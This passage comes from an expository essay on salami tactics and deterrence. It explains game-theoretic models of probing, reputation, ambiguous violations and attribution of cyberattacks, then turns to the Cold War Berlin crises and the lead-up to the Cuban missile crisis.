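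Without commitment, rupture is again certain if the prober's later demands respond smoothly to its earlier ones. Gieczewski leaves open whether such equilibria exist in general. Several of his main results still hold when the defender can choose from a limited set of shows of force, each carrying some risk of war. He doesn't know what happens if the defender can vary that risk continuously.

These results are provisional. Gieczewski labels both the August 2023 draft and the later slides preliminary and incomplete, and his web page still listed *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* as a working paper in June 2026. The results for far-sighted defenders deserve more caution than the calculation for an impatient defender, which is simple enough to check by hand.

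Tirole had already found that shocks make little difference if the prober sees them before choosing its demand. The escalation returns when the prober doesn't know the defender's momentary situation. In this model, a defender that keeps its domestic troubles secret encourages the prober to nibble, even though it might expect to gain from secrecy. If the prober could see that an election had made the defender touchy this month, it could ease off for a month instead of gambling.

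### What the defender learns about the prober

So far only the prober has had anything to learn, but Powell's declining state, described earlier, doesn't know what the rising state wants. Fearon describes Powell's model as a game of timing, in which one side decides when to stop conceding and fight, and the other decides when to stop demanding. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) classes it as a war of attrition, in which each side holds on in the hope that the other will give up first.

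Suppose a war now would lose the defender 30 units. A concession loses it 5, and if the rising state then demands more, war will lose it a further 40, because it will be weaker. Conceding is better if the rising state has more than a 3 in 8 chance of being satisfied. A state with modest aims stops once it has what it wants, so each further demand makes modest aims less likely. The defender gives way several times, learns a little more about its opponent each time, and fights when the chance of satisfying it has fallen too low. Powell found that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

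Powell's model fixes the rate of demands in advance, so the prober can't adjust the size of a slice to what it has learned. In Gieczewski's model, the prober mainly makes such adjustments, but the defender already knows its aims. In most real disputes each side is uncertain about the other, and neither model covers that case.

### When a small violation justifies a large response

The defender can sometimes learn as much from a single violation as from a long series. In the earlier example, where a stake of 100 was taken in slices of 5, a 1 in 10 chance that the prober planned a campaign was too low to justify a response that used up 20.

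That calculation used the same 1 in 10 before and after the violation. But if the defender has threatened to fight, and potential probers believe it, then harmless neighbours will keep well away from the line. Suppose only 2 per cent of them cross it, perhaps by mistake, against 90 per cent of those with large ambitions, who expect a fight eventually and don't mind having it now. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a party who has crossed is ambitious is

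$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.83.$$

Responding now saves about 84 and uses up 20. The threat is credible because the violation occurred in spite of it.

Gurantz and Hirsch (2017) analyse this mechanism in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*. In their model, the violation is valuable in itself and also useful in a later war. They derive conditions under which even a very minor violation works as a test of future belligerence, so that the defender will go to war over it even though it previously thought the challenger was probably harmless. They also find that fear can benefit the defender, because a defender with no worries about the future would never fight over something worth 5, and everyone would know that.

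The opposite outcome is equally consistent in the numerical example. If nobody believes the threat, harmless and ambitious neighbours all cross the line, so crossing it doesn't reveal which kind a neighbour is. The probability of a campaign stays at 1 in 10, and the defender doesn't respond. The two outcomes differ because of beliefs alone, since the stakes and costs are the same in both.

A violation is more informative the more rarely a harmless party would commit it, and its size matters only indirectly. In the example, if more than about 53 per cent of harmless neighbours would do the same, the probability of a campaign stays below the 0.16 at which a response is worthwhile. A prober can therefore protect itself by choosing acts that innocent parties often commit, such as straying over a border or fishing in the wrong waters. It can also supply an innocent motive for an unusual act. In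 *Salami Tactics*, Maass cites Hitler's appeal to national self-determination when he annexed Austria. Maass also lists reasons why leaders in a long rivalry tend to be too suspicious instead, including the habit of attributing an opponent's unwelcome acts to hostility when circumstances forced them. A defender with that habit will resist too often, but it will also be harder to exploit with salami tactics.

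### Punishing early to build a reputation

A defender may also resist to influence the next prober. The standard model is the chain-store game, which the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If a rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. By the same reasoning as with the twentieth slice, the chain should share the market in every town. Selten accepted this logic but thought that in practice he would fight early entrants and expect that to deter later ones. He called this conflict between logic and practice a paradox.

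David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a resolution in 1982. They supposed that the rivals can't quite rule out that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to imitate a tough one.

In a version of the game with twenty probers, they act one after another, and each sees what happened to those before. A prober gains 1/2 if the defender lets its violation pass and loses 1/2 if the defender resists, so it goes ahead only if it puts the chance of resistance below 1/2. Every prober starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that the defender is tough. In the Kreps and Wilson equilibrium, an ordinary defender with eight or more probers left, including the current one, would certainly resist. With seven left, the chance of resistance is 64 per cent, still enough to deter. With six left, it drops to 32 per cent, so the fifteenth prober is the first to make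 an attempt. The 1 per cent suspicion is enough to deter the first fourteen without the defender having to resist any of them.

If the defender resists that attempt when it comes, probers raise their estimate of the chance that the defender is tough from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, just enough to make the next prober hesitate. If the defender lets the violation pass, the estimate falls to zero, because a tough defender would always have resisted, and every later prober goes ahead.

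In the chain-store game, a resolute defender always resists, so an unanswered probe is decisive evidence of weakness. In Gieczewski's example, even a resolute defender often lets small probes go, so an unanswered one only lowered a probability from 2 per cent to 1.9.

Levine and Ohanian (2024) model this difference in *When to Appease and When to Punish*. An attacker can use a small attack to look for weakness and may follow it with a larger one. In one equilibrium, appeasement is not a sign of weakness because strong and weak defenders both let the small attack pass, and a strong defender punishes the larger one. In another, they respond differently to the small attack, so appeasement does reveal weakness. Levine and Ohanian apply the model to Chamberlain's dealings with Hitler and Putin's invasion of Ukraine, among other cases. Such cases do little to test the model, because it allows both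 outcomes and fits failed appeasement as easily as successful appeasement.

Reputation also requires a defender who is still around to use it. A chain survives a price war and goes on to the next town. In Tirole's model, refusing ends the relationship, so nobody can refuse now to build a reputation for later. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when players' own actions affect the chance that play ends permanently, reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose every action is visible. This weakness applies to a threat of all-out war but not to a threat that the defender can carry out repeatedly. Even repeatable responses use up troops and money that the defender may need against someone else. A strong defender with many potential challengers may therefore leave one of them unanswered, and observers who understand its position won't conclude that it is weak.

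### Hiding strength and feigning weakness

The defender knows that the prober is watching, which gives it a motive to mislead, usually by exaggerating its resolve. *Dynamic Screening*, a post on the *Journal of Politics* blog, summarises Fearon's 1995 argument that states claim more resolve than they have to win concessions, and that rivals who can't check the claim may reject a serious demand.

A defender can also benefit from feigning weakness, if it pretends that it can't bear any more. Economists call the underlying problem the ratchet effect. A worker who finishes early shows the employer that the quota could be higher, so a capable worker slows down to look like a struggling one. A defender can do the same by protesting bitterly at a violation it could easily absorb. Unlike the defender in Tirole's model, the worker can fall short without ending the relationship, and in the standard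 ratchet models the employer may never find out how much the worker could have done.

A partial answer to a probe can reveal that the defender is willing to concede more. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) models costless threats and finds that in many bargaining situations, a higher demand makes a state look more willing to fight for a better outcome. A compromise offer leads the other side to think that the state would concede even more. States in the model make such offers anyway, so a defender who answers a probe with a compromise may be knowingly accepting this damage to its apparent resolve.

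A defender may also want to hide its readiness to fight, because a prober that discovers it can arm, look for allies or strike first instead of backing down. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) allows for such responses and finds that war can occur because resolute states decline to reveal their resolve. Suppose the defender would lose 20 units in a fight if the prober is unprepared and 35 if the prober has had warning. If the defender expects a fight unless it speaks up, a warning reduces its expected loss only if it has at least a 43 per cent chance of preventing the fight. Below that, the defender does better to say nothing and prepare, and the prober can't tell its silence from acquiescence.

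## How do ambiguity and deniability weaken a deterrent?

In the models described so far, the defender always knows exactly what the prober has done, but real violations are often ambiguous. A new building on a disputed reef may be a weather station or a radar post. A cyberattack may come from a rival government or teenage hackers. A patrol, or a drone over a NATO country, may have crossed the border on orders or by mistake. The defender can be unsure how large a violation was, who committed it, and whether it was intentional, and each doubt weakens the threat in a different way.

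### How large was the violation?

In Wolitzky's model, the only doubt is about how much the prober has taken. Two parties divide something worth 1. The prober takes an amount $x$, and the defender then accepts or fights. If it accepts, the prober gets $x$ and the defender gets $1-x$. If it fights, both get 0. Both sides know these payoffs, so both know that the defender's threshold is exactly 1. The prober can take more than 1, which would leave the defender worse off than a fight. But the defender sees only a signal $s$, which equals $x$ plus a random error, and any amount taken can produce any signal.

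If the defender could see exactly how much the prober took, the prober would take 1 and the defender would accept. If the defender sees only a signal that contains errors, it can't always accept, because the prober would then take more than 1. Nor can the prober settle on less than 1, because the defender would come to expect this and dismiss any alarming signal as an error, so the prober could safely take more. In the only outcome with any peace, the prober takes exactly 1 and the defender, who then loses nothing by fighting, fights whenever the signal exceeds a cutoff $s^*$. Only these fights stop the prober from taking more, so they must sometimes happen, even though each side knows the other's preferences and the defender correctly believes that the prober took 1.

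To find the cutoff, let $F(s^*|x)$ be the probability that the defender accepts when the prober takes $x$. The prober's expected gain is $xF(s^*|x)$. Taking slightly more brings in extra with probability $F$, but it also lowers the chance of acceptance, at a rate written $F_x$, which is negative. The prober is content with $x = 1$ only if the two effects cancel there:

$$F(s^*|1) + F_x(s^*|1) = 0.$$

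If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\theta$, the condition becomes $\phi(z)/\Phi(z) = \theta$, where $z = (s^*-1)/\theta$ and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability.

| Standard deviation of the error | Defender fights if the signal exceeds | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 62% |

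(Wolitzky's text attaches the 30 per cent to a variance of 0.5, but the condition gives that figure for a standard deviation of 0.5. A variance of 0.5 gives about 44 per cent.)

Taking a little less would make a fight less likely, but it would also lower the prober's expected gain. With a standard deviation of 0.1, taking 0.99 instead of 1 would reduce the chance of a fight from 4.5 to 3.7 per cent and the expected gain from 0.9546 to 0.9537. Announcing the smaller claim doesn't help either, because a prober who had taken 1.2 would say the same. With a standard deviation of 1, the defender fights over signals as low as 0.70, although it would accept a claim it knew to be 0.70.

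These are the lowest possible chances of a fight. The model also has equilibria in which the prober always takes too much and the defender always fights. Wolitzky focuses on the most peaceful equilibrium, partly because it approaches the standard result as the errors shrink.

Ambiguity harms the prober in this model. The prober's expected gain is the chance of acceptance, so it falls from about 0.95 to 0.38 down the table, while the defender gets 0 in every row. A prober who plays only once does best with the clearest possible claims. Ambiguity helps the prober only when the game is repeated.

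### A line that both sides can see

Suppose the game continues indefinitely and both sides see each signal. The prober takes some $x$ below 1. The defender accepts if the signal is below a cutoff and fights if it is above, and each fight carries some risk of permanent conflict, which restrains the prober. The defender also needs a reason to fight, because it knows the prober took less than 1 and would rather overlook a signal above the cutoff. Overlooking one therefore leads to permanent conflict for certain. Wolitzky compares this arrangement to the tripwires and plate-glass windows that Schelling thought essential to deterrence. If both sides are patient enough, and a high enough signal is overwhelming evidence of a large claim, such strategies can support any division, and even a defender who keeps nearly everything rarely has to fight.

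If only the defender sees the signal, the arrangement fails. The prober can't tell whether the defender has overlooked a bad signal, so nothing forces the defender to respond to one. The defender would accept every time as long as the prober took less than 1. The prober could then take more without affecting later rounds, because they depend only on whether the defender accepted. Wherever the defender accepts, the prober therefore takes the full 1, as it does in the single game.

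Wolitzky proves this for a large class of strategies, in which the prober reacts only to the record of what the defender accepted and refused, and the defender reacts only to that record and the latest signal. A defender who also reacted to older signals might do better. But the simplest strategies that use older signals fail if the signal affects the defender's payoff even slightly, and Wolitzky leaves open whether more complicated ones would work.

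Deterrence can fail even when fights are rare. When both sides are patient, a very small chance of a fight is enough to keep the prober from taking more than the defender would give up without fighting. An outside observer would see a calm relationship, even though the prober takes everything up to that limit. Wolitzky advises defenders to commit to publishing what they detect. Firms and governments hit by cyberattacks often keep them secret instead, because an announcement would force them to decide on a response.

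Two variants bring the model closer to salami tactics. In one, the prober's claim can grow but never shrink. In the other, the first refusal begins a permanent conflict. Neither restriction changes what the two sides can expect to gain, whether the signals are public or private. With public signals and irreversible conflict, the defender accepts every claim and no longer fights over each bad signal, but a signal above the cutoff may lead to permanent conflict from the next round on.

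When conflict is irreversible, the chance that peace has survived shrinks towards zero over time in every equilibrium, for both kinds of signal. Otherwise, there would be a date after which conflict was very unlikely, and the prober could wait for it and then take the maximum in every round, because no signal could prove what it had done. Conflict is also eventually certain in Gieczewski's model, but there the prober doesn't know the defender's threshold. Here both sides know it, and the defender's poor view of the violations is enough to make conflict certain. The result doesn't establish how soon conflict comes. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per round, peace would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 rounds.

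### Who did it?

A defender who knows how much it has lost may still not know whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) distinguish three errors in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* and illustrate each with a cyber incident. In a *detection failure*, the defender misses the attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking its centrifuges. In a *misidentification*, the defender blames the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In a *false alarm*, there was no attack. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

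In the model, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to attack. The defender then sees an imperfect signal and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. An attacker loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains $y$ by retaliating against the guilty party and loses $1-y$ by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only if the probability of guilt exceeds $1-y$.

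This rule favours a prober who takes small slices. With $y = 0.25$, the defender must be 75 per cent sure of the culprit. If the violation is so minor that punishing the right party is worth only 0.05, the defender must be 95 per cent sure. The defender therefore needs to be surer of the culprit to punish a minor violation than a major one, unless it can also make its response small enough that a mistake would do little harm.

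A potential attacker weighs its gain against how much attacking would raise its chance of being punished, so it has less reason to hold back if it expects to be blamed anyway. If the defender would retaliate against it 60 per cent of the time after an attack and 20 per cent of the time when it had done nothing, the threat deters only attacks whose gain is less than 40 per cent of the harm the attacker would suffer from retaliation.

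Doubt about the culprit also lets one attacker's aggression encourage other, unrelated attackers. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less, so the others face less risk and attack more too. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a convenient cover because it already had a record of such attacks. Baliga and colleagues find that the rivals most worth imitating are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A defender who concentrates on its worst enemy may therefore encourage everyone else, and their attacks give that enemy more cover.

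### When better attribution backfires

Some improvements in the defender's information, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are obvious, always help in this model. Others can increase the number of attacks if the attackers know what the defender can see.

In one example, a single attacker gains 1/3 from an attack, and the defender retaliates if it is at least 50 per cent sure that an attack occurred. A suspicious trace appears after 3/4 of attacks, but also 1/4 of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks 25 per cent of the time, so when a trace appears, there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack occurred. The defender retaliates after two-thirds of traces.

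The defender then discovers a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and can find it in 1/4 of attacks. It retaliates whenever it finds the code, but a 1/4 chance of punishment doesn't deter an attack worth 1/3. When the defender finds an ordinary trace without the code, it now has more reason to suspect a false alarm. At the old rate of attack, it would be only 40 per cent sure that an attack had occurred, and would stop retaliating after ordinary traces. The attacker therefore attacks more often, and the rate of attack rises to 33 per cent, at which point an ordinary trace again makes the defender 50 per cent sure.

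Detecting more attacks can weaken a deterrent if the new detections are hard to attribute. In a hypothetical case, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Signal A usually indicates an Israeli attack, and signal B always indicates a Saudi one. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent.

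Iran now begins to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce signal B. The probability that Saudi Arabia is responsible for a B signal drops from 100 per cent to 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating after B signals and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. More of the A signals then come from Saudi attacks, and the probability that Israel is responsible for an A signal falls from 76 per cent to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating after A signals as well, so Israel also attacks at every opportunity, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

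A defender can do better by committing in advance to retaliate more readily than it would later choose to. Every attacker then attacks less often, or at least no more often. But the best commitment may involve *less* retaliation after the most doubtful signals, because an ambiguous alarm is more likely to be false once attacks have become rare. Adding a milder weapon makes a threat against small steps more credible, as argued earlier, but it can also weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may use it in place of the harsher punishment that was keeping attackers away.

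Baliga and colleagues support the model with anecdotes rather than a test, and they assume that retaliation is worthwhile once the culprit is known. That assumption often fails for a single slice, because defenders are usually reluctant to fight over something small. Attribution problems add to that reluctance.

### Accidents and excuses

A defender may know who crossed the line and how far, but not whether they meant to. Schelling's prober exploits this by waiting for the response before deciding whether to call the trespass an accident. Suppose an unopposed trespass gains the prober 5 and an open retreat loses it 20. It should then try only if it thinks the defender is more than 80 per cent likely to give way. If it can blame a lost patrol and lose only 2, a 29 per cent chance is enough. The excuse therefore encourages probing even if the defender is just as likely to resist as before.

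Such excuses work because real accidents happen. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the examples of an East German official on the motorway to Berlin who never received his instructions and a vehicle that really did break down in the wrong lane. A defender has to tolerate some incidents like these, so a prober can imitate them.

Repeated incidents make an innocent explanation less believable. Suppose an innocent neighbour has a border incident in one month out of five, a prober has one in nine months out of ten, and the defender starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that it faces a prober. After one month with an incident, that chance rises to 33 per cent. After two such months in a row it is 69 per cent, and after three it is 91 per cent. A defender who wants to be 90 per cent sure must wait for three incidents before acting. The prober can gain more time by varying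 the incidents, so that a stray patrol, a fishing dispute and a stalled lorry look unrelated.

Harm may also seem smaller when people think it was accidental. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which 55 people read about a man who diverted a river and caused a water shortage, then glanced at an itemised list of the damage, which came to $2,862. Those who believed he had acted accidentally estimated the total at $2,753 on average, while those who believed he had acted deliberately estimated $5,120. Governments have more time and expertise to assess damage than these readers did. But if officials share the bias, a convincing excuse makes a violation look both less deliberate and less harmful, and both effects help keep it below the threshold.

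Defenders can exploit uncertainty too. Schelling suggested that a defender who can't respond reliably to every small violation might gain from a reputation for sometimes overreacting. He compared this to "an occasional booby trap placed at random". A prober that can't predict which violation will provoke an overreaction is less confident that its excuses will work.

### Denial when everyone knows

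Deniability doesn't require real doubt about who carried out an attack. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) separates such doubt from the attacker's political ability to deny the attack. Israel bombed a nuclear site in Syria in 2007 and did not acknowledge it for more than ten years. Iran denied involvement in the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's oil installations, although video footage suggested otherwise. An attacker can create deniability by working through a *proxy* (an armed group or other agent that acts for it) or by using an unfamiliar method such as a cyber operation.

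An obviously false denial can still help the attacker, because the defender often has to justify its response to allies and voters. The defender may be unable to use its best evidence, since publishing it could reveal how the defender detects attacks or expose a weakness it hasn't repaired. If the defender keeps the evidence to itself, it resembles the defender with private signals in Wolitzky's model, and the prober can't tell which violations the defender has knowingly let pass. Claiming to have secret proof is a poor substitute for publishing it, because states have an incentive to exaggerate their ability to attribute cyberattacks (Edwards et al., 2017), which gives a prober reason to discount such claims.

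Whether deniability prevents retaliation is less clear. Sukin and Hedgecock asked US military cadets (735 of them, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts*) how the United States should respond to hypothetical attacks. The cadets were more inclined to escalate after a deniable attack than after an undeniable one, but they preferred milder forms of escalation. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this by arguing that letting the attack pass would give the attacker free rein, while punishing only its proxy would do the attacker little harm.

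A prober could still benefit from retaliation that is more likely but milder. If deniability raised the chance of retaliation from 50 to 60 per cent but halved the damage from 20 units to 10, the expected damage would fall from 10 units to 6. The experiment doesn't provide such figures, and cadets answering a survey may not respond as a government would in a crisis. But the finding suggests that a defender may respond to deniable slices often and still fail to make them unprofitable.

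### What the prober gives up by denying

A prober who denies an act can't openly use it to make demands. Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, report that people are less willing to comply with an attacker's demands when nobody has claimed the attack. That makes sense, because a victim who gives in to an anonymous attacker can't hold anyone to the bargain. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks can damage an opponent's capabilities but often do little by themselves to deter or coerce.

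Denial also makes it harder for the prober to convey that its aims are limited, because a state that says it isn't involved can't promise to stop after one more island. If a defender is trying to work out whether a concession would satisfy its rival, as in Powell's model, a rival that won't admit to any demands gives it no reassurance. The defender may then fight earlier than it would against a rival with modest aims that made its claims openly.

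In *Covert Communication* (2017), the political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that covert action can communicate resolve because adversaries and local allies usually notice it even when the public doesn't, and that its costs and risks make the signal credible. One of their examples is President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia. Lawfare's review of Carson's book *Secret Wars* describes a similar argument that a state intervening secretly shows both that it is serious and that it wants to avoid an open provocation, which can help both sides keep a war limited.

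The disagreement depends largely on whom the prober is hiding from. If the defender's leaders know the truth and only its voters don't, the prober can still communicate its resolve and limits, and the leaders can let the matter drop without public pressure to retaliate. If the leaders are also in doubt, the prober is harder to punish, but it has more trouble communicating its resolve and limits.

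Anonymity hinders a slice less than a demand, since a slice succeeds if the defender does nothing. But a prober who wants a recognised right to what it has taken must eventually admit to taking it. A state that says its patrol was lost, for example, can't use that patrol to establish a right of passage. The soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia initially denied that they were its own, but it openly annexed Crimea before the end of the month.

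## What happened when deterrents were probed in the Cold War?

Governments probed each other throughout the Cold War and often denied it. Declassified records now show how the defenders reasoned, but they show much less about what the probers intended.

### Berlin and the routes to it

After the Second World War the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France each took a sector of Berlin, although the city lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The three western sectors became West Berlin, which depended on a few roads, railways, canals and air corridors across Soviet-controlled land. The Western garrison was too small to hold the city and served mainly as a tripwire, since an attack on it would have meant war with all three Western powers.

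Cutting West Berlin off was less risky than attacking it. A CIA history lists what the West could have done in response: evacuate, sit out a siege, or try to force troops through from West Germany. All three carried a risk of war.

Soviet forces tried to isolate West Berlin in June 1948 by stopping road, rail and water traffic. May writes in *America's Berlin* that ordinary Americans then began to think a major war was possible. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, first called for a military response, but he dropped the idea and asked for an airlift (Trauschweizer 2006, *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie*). An armed convoy that met Soviet troops on the road would have had to shoot or turn back. Aircraft could fly over them, so the Soviet side would have had to fire first to stop the supplies, and it chose not to. The airlift was expensive, but the West could repeat it every day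 without starting a war. The Soviet side lifted the blockade in May 1949.

In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. Smaller steps followed, which Kempton Jenkins, an American diplomat in the city from 1958 to 1960, described in an oral history for ADST. East German guards replaced Soviet officers at checkpoints and tried to stamp East German visas into American passports. Trains arrived in West Berlin flying East German flags. The West did not recognise East Germany, and accepting a stamp or a flag would have implied that it did. The American mission wanted to keep its passports out of sight, but Washington told staff to hold them up to the window, where the guards could see but not stamp them.

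Jenkins also recalled East German guards seizing a six-truck American convoy and standing on the running boards while the soldiers refused to get out. The American commander demanded the convoy's release within two hours and had his tanks load live ammunition and move off in view of Soviet observers. The Soviet authorities let the trucks go. Jenkins told the story more than thirty years later and misdated other events of the period, so the details may be wrong. He may be describing the November 1958 convoy incident discussed earlier, although that account has half as many trucks.

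### What the wall left alone

On 25 July 1961 President Kennedy promised that the Communists would not drive the West out of Berlin "either gradually or by force", according to a State Department booklet in the CIA's archive. He evidently had salami tactics in mind. But the promise did not cover the whole city. His "Three Essentials", which AlliiertenMuseum's *The Second Berlin Crisis 1958 to 1962* dates to the same month, were the Western garrisons, free access, and the freedom of the people of West Berlin. On 9 August his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told American ambassadors to separate vital interests from those that were important but not worth a war. He named the Western presence in West Berlin and physical access to it as the two vital interests, according to a document in the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Wall, Fifty Years Ago* (2011).

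Early on Sunday 13 August, East German police and soldiers closed the border between East and West Berlin with barbed wire, which they soon replaced with concrete. The closure ended free movement within the city but did not affect anything on Rusk's list.

| Western position in Berlin | What happened to it in 1961 | Western response |
|---|---|---|
| Garrison in West Berlin | No change | About 1,500 more American troops |
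| Access from West Germany | The wall left it open | Continued planning for a blockade |
| Entry of Allied officials to East Berlin | Guards demanded papers in October | Armed escorts and tanks, then a compromise |
| Movement of Germans between the two halves | Ended on 13 August | Protests |

East Germany had an urgent reason to close the border that had little to do with testing the West. More than 100,000 people had fled in the first half of the year, mostly through West Berlin, and in July over 1,100 were leaving every day. Khrushchev secretly approved the closure early that month, at the request of the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht. On 30 July the American senator William Fulbright said on television that the East Germans had a right to close their border. His remark came too late to prompt the plan, though it may have reassured the planners.

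Western diplomats disagreed about the motive from the start. Telegrams in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962* record a meeting in Bonn on 14 August. The West German foreign minister and the French ambassador thought the East might be testing the West's reaction to the gradual creation of a "free city", Khrushchev's term for a West Berlin without Western troops. The British and American ambassadors thought the refugees had forced Ulbricht to act. All four agreed that the West's reaction would affect later Communist moves whatever the motive.

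Two days later the American mission in Berlin reported that the East had taken a "big slice of salami" and would soon want more. It asked for countermeasures that would "overshoot the mark", arguing that a penalty that merely fitted the violation wouldn't deter the next one. It cited September 1960, when West Germany answered new East German restrictions by cancelling a trade agreement, which the mission believed had interrupted the encroachments for about a year. This is a single case, and the mission cited it in support of the stronger response it wanted.

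Kennedy's advisers had already considered possible reprisals on 15 August. Some were trivial, such as boycotting a trade fair in Leipzig, while others might have started an exchange of reprisals that put access to West Berlin at risk. Rusk said they had to keep "shooting issues and non-shooting issues separate", and the group agreed that the border closure was not a shooting issue. Kennedy had his own reasons for restraint. The History Reader's *President Kennedy and the Berlin Wall* quotes him as saying that if American tanks knocked the wall down, the East could build another a hundred yards back. He also doubted that Khrushchev would need a wall if he meant to seize the whole city.

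Both the mission and the White House expected retaliation to be costly and unlikely to reopen the border. In terms of Maass's model, they disagreed about $x_D$, the further losses to expect if the West did nothing. The mission expected large losses, whereas Kennedy believed the wall made an attack on West Berlin less likely.

Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin, wrote to Kennedy on 16 August that inaction would damage trust in the West and embolden the East. Kennedy replied that only war could reverse the border closure and that nobody had ever proposed going to war over it. He sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson to West Berlin, along with a battle group of about 1,500 men that travelled by motorway. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, objected that 12,000 or 13,000 men could do little there that the existing 10,000 or 11,000 couldn't. But the reinforcement had a political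 purpose, to show that the threat still covered West Berlin.

The Allies had no plan for a divided Berlin, although many experts had expected the East to divide the city one day. A case study in the National Archives, written later by a member of the Berlin Task Force, explains that the Allies had spent years preparing for a threat to their access to the city, including with plans for armed probes of their own along the motorway.

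### Who was probing whom at Checkpoint Charlie?

In September Kennedy sent Clay back to Berlin as his special representative. Clay believed that Khrushchev would restrain Ulbricht only if the situation began to look dangerous. On 21 September he flew by helicopter to Steinstücken, a village of 190 people that belonged to the American sector but was surrounded by East German territory. The next day he returned and left three military policemen there, and American helicopters took out seven refugees. Norstad thought that such probes carried a very high risk of war. Clay also had a replica of the wall built, and American soldiers practised tearing it down. Soviet intelligence found out, and officials in Moscow began to fear an American move into East Berlin.

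Since 1945, American officials had driven into East Berlin without showing identification. On 22 October 1961, East German police stopped the senior American diplomat Allan Lightner and his wife on their way to the opera and asked for their papers. The Lightners refused, and armed American soldiers eventually escorted him through. A Soviet officer admitted that the police had exceeded their authority, but two days later the police turned back two American vehicles. Trauschweizer says it is unclear whether the Soviet officer was sincere or whether the East Germans were acting on their own.

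On 25 October, after another refusal, ten American tanks drove up to Checkpoint Charlie, and jeeps escorted two officers through. The next day Clay suggested a raid into East Berlin to tear down parts of the wall. Rusk rejected it and reminded him that entry to East Berlin was not a vital interest. On 27 October ten Soviet tanks took up positions opposite the American ones. According to the Atlantic Council, Khrushchev had ordered the crews to obscure their national markings and wear unmarked black uniforms. Clay then heard that twenty more Soviet tanks were on their way, which would match the number of American tanks in the city, and he took this as a sign of caution. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, arranged a way out through a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, and both sides withdrew on 28 October.

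Clay wanted to make the Soviet authorities show publicly that they, not Ulbricht, controlled East Berlin, and he succeeded. But the East Germans also gained, because according to the task force study, only Americans in uniform still crossed without showing identification afterwards. The United States settled for requiring Soviet officials to identify themselves too.

Rusk later called the episode a "silly confrontation", and most recent historians have condemned Clay for taking the risk. Trauschweizer argues that Kennedy knew of Clay's intentions and backed him, because showing willingness to use force improved the American position in negotiations. Khrushchev had some reason to see himself as the defender, since American tanks had arrived at the border first and American soldiers had rehearsed demolishing the wall.

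The harassment continued, so the mission's forecast was partly right. In February 1962 the Soviet Union announced temporary closures of the air corridors for military exercises. Clay wanted fighters to escort civilian aircraft. Kennedy refused, and the two sides eventually settled on allowing flights in the corridors only above 10,000 feet. Clay thought this gave up Allied rights needlessly.

In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Rusk wrote that the Soviet aim on the ground was "to harass, not block". Under the plan he described, an Allied convoy could continue through minor interference but could fire only if fired upon. If it met sizeable troop units in defensive positions, it would protest and withdraw when ordered.

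In October 1963 Soviet troops detained American convoys in a dispute over when soldiers had to climb down from their trucks at checkpoints. When one convoy tried to drive on without clearance, armoured personnel carriers blocked the road. The Allies had never agreed on a common procedure. In response, they adopted one and told the Soviet authorities, who replied with a compatible version. Test convoys passed without trouble in November. The procedure was essentially the one the Americans had already been using, but the Soviet side now knew what it was and the British had agreed to follow it.

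### Cuba

Kennedy was more explicit about Cuba. His statement of 4 September 1962, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*, listed the Soviet equipment his government had found there, including torpedo boats with short-range missiles. About 3,500 Soviet technicians were in Cuba or on their way. He reported no organised Soviet combat force, no Soviet bases and no offensive ground-to-ground missiles, and warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if that changed. According to Realtime1960s' *JFK*, he told reporters on 13 September that military action was not justified for the moment, but that the United States would act swiftly if its security required it.

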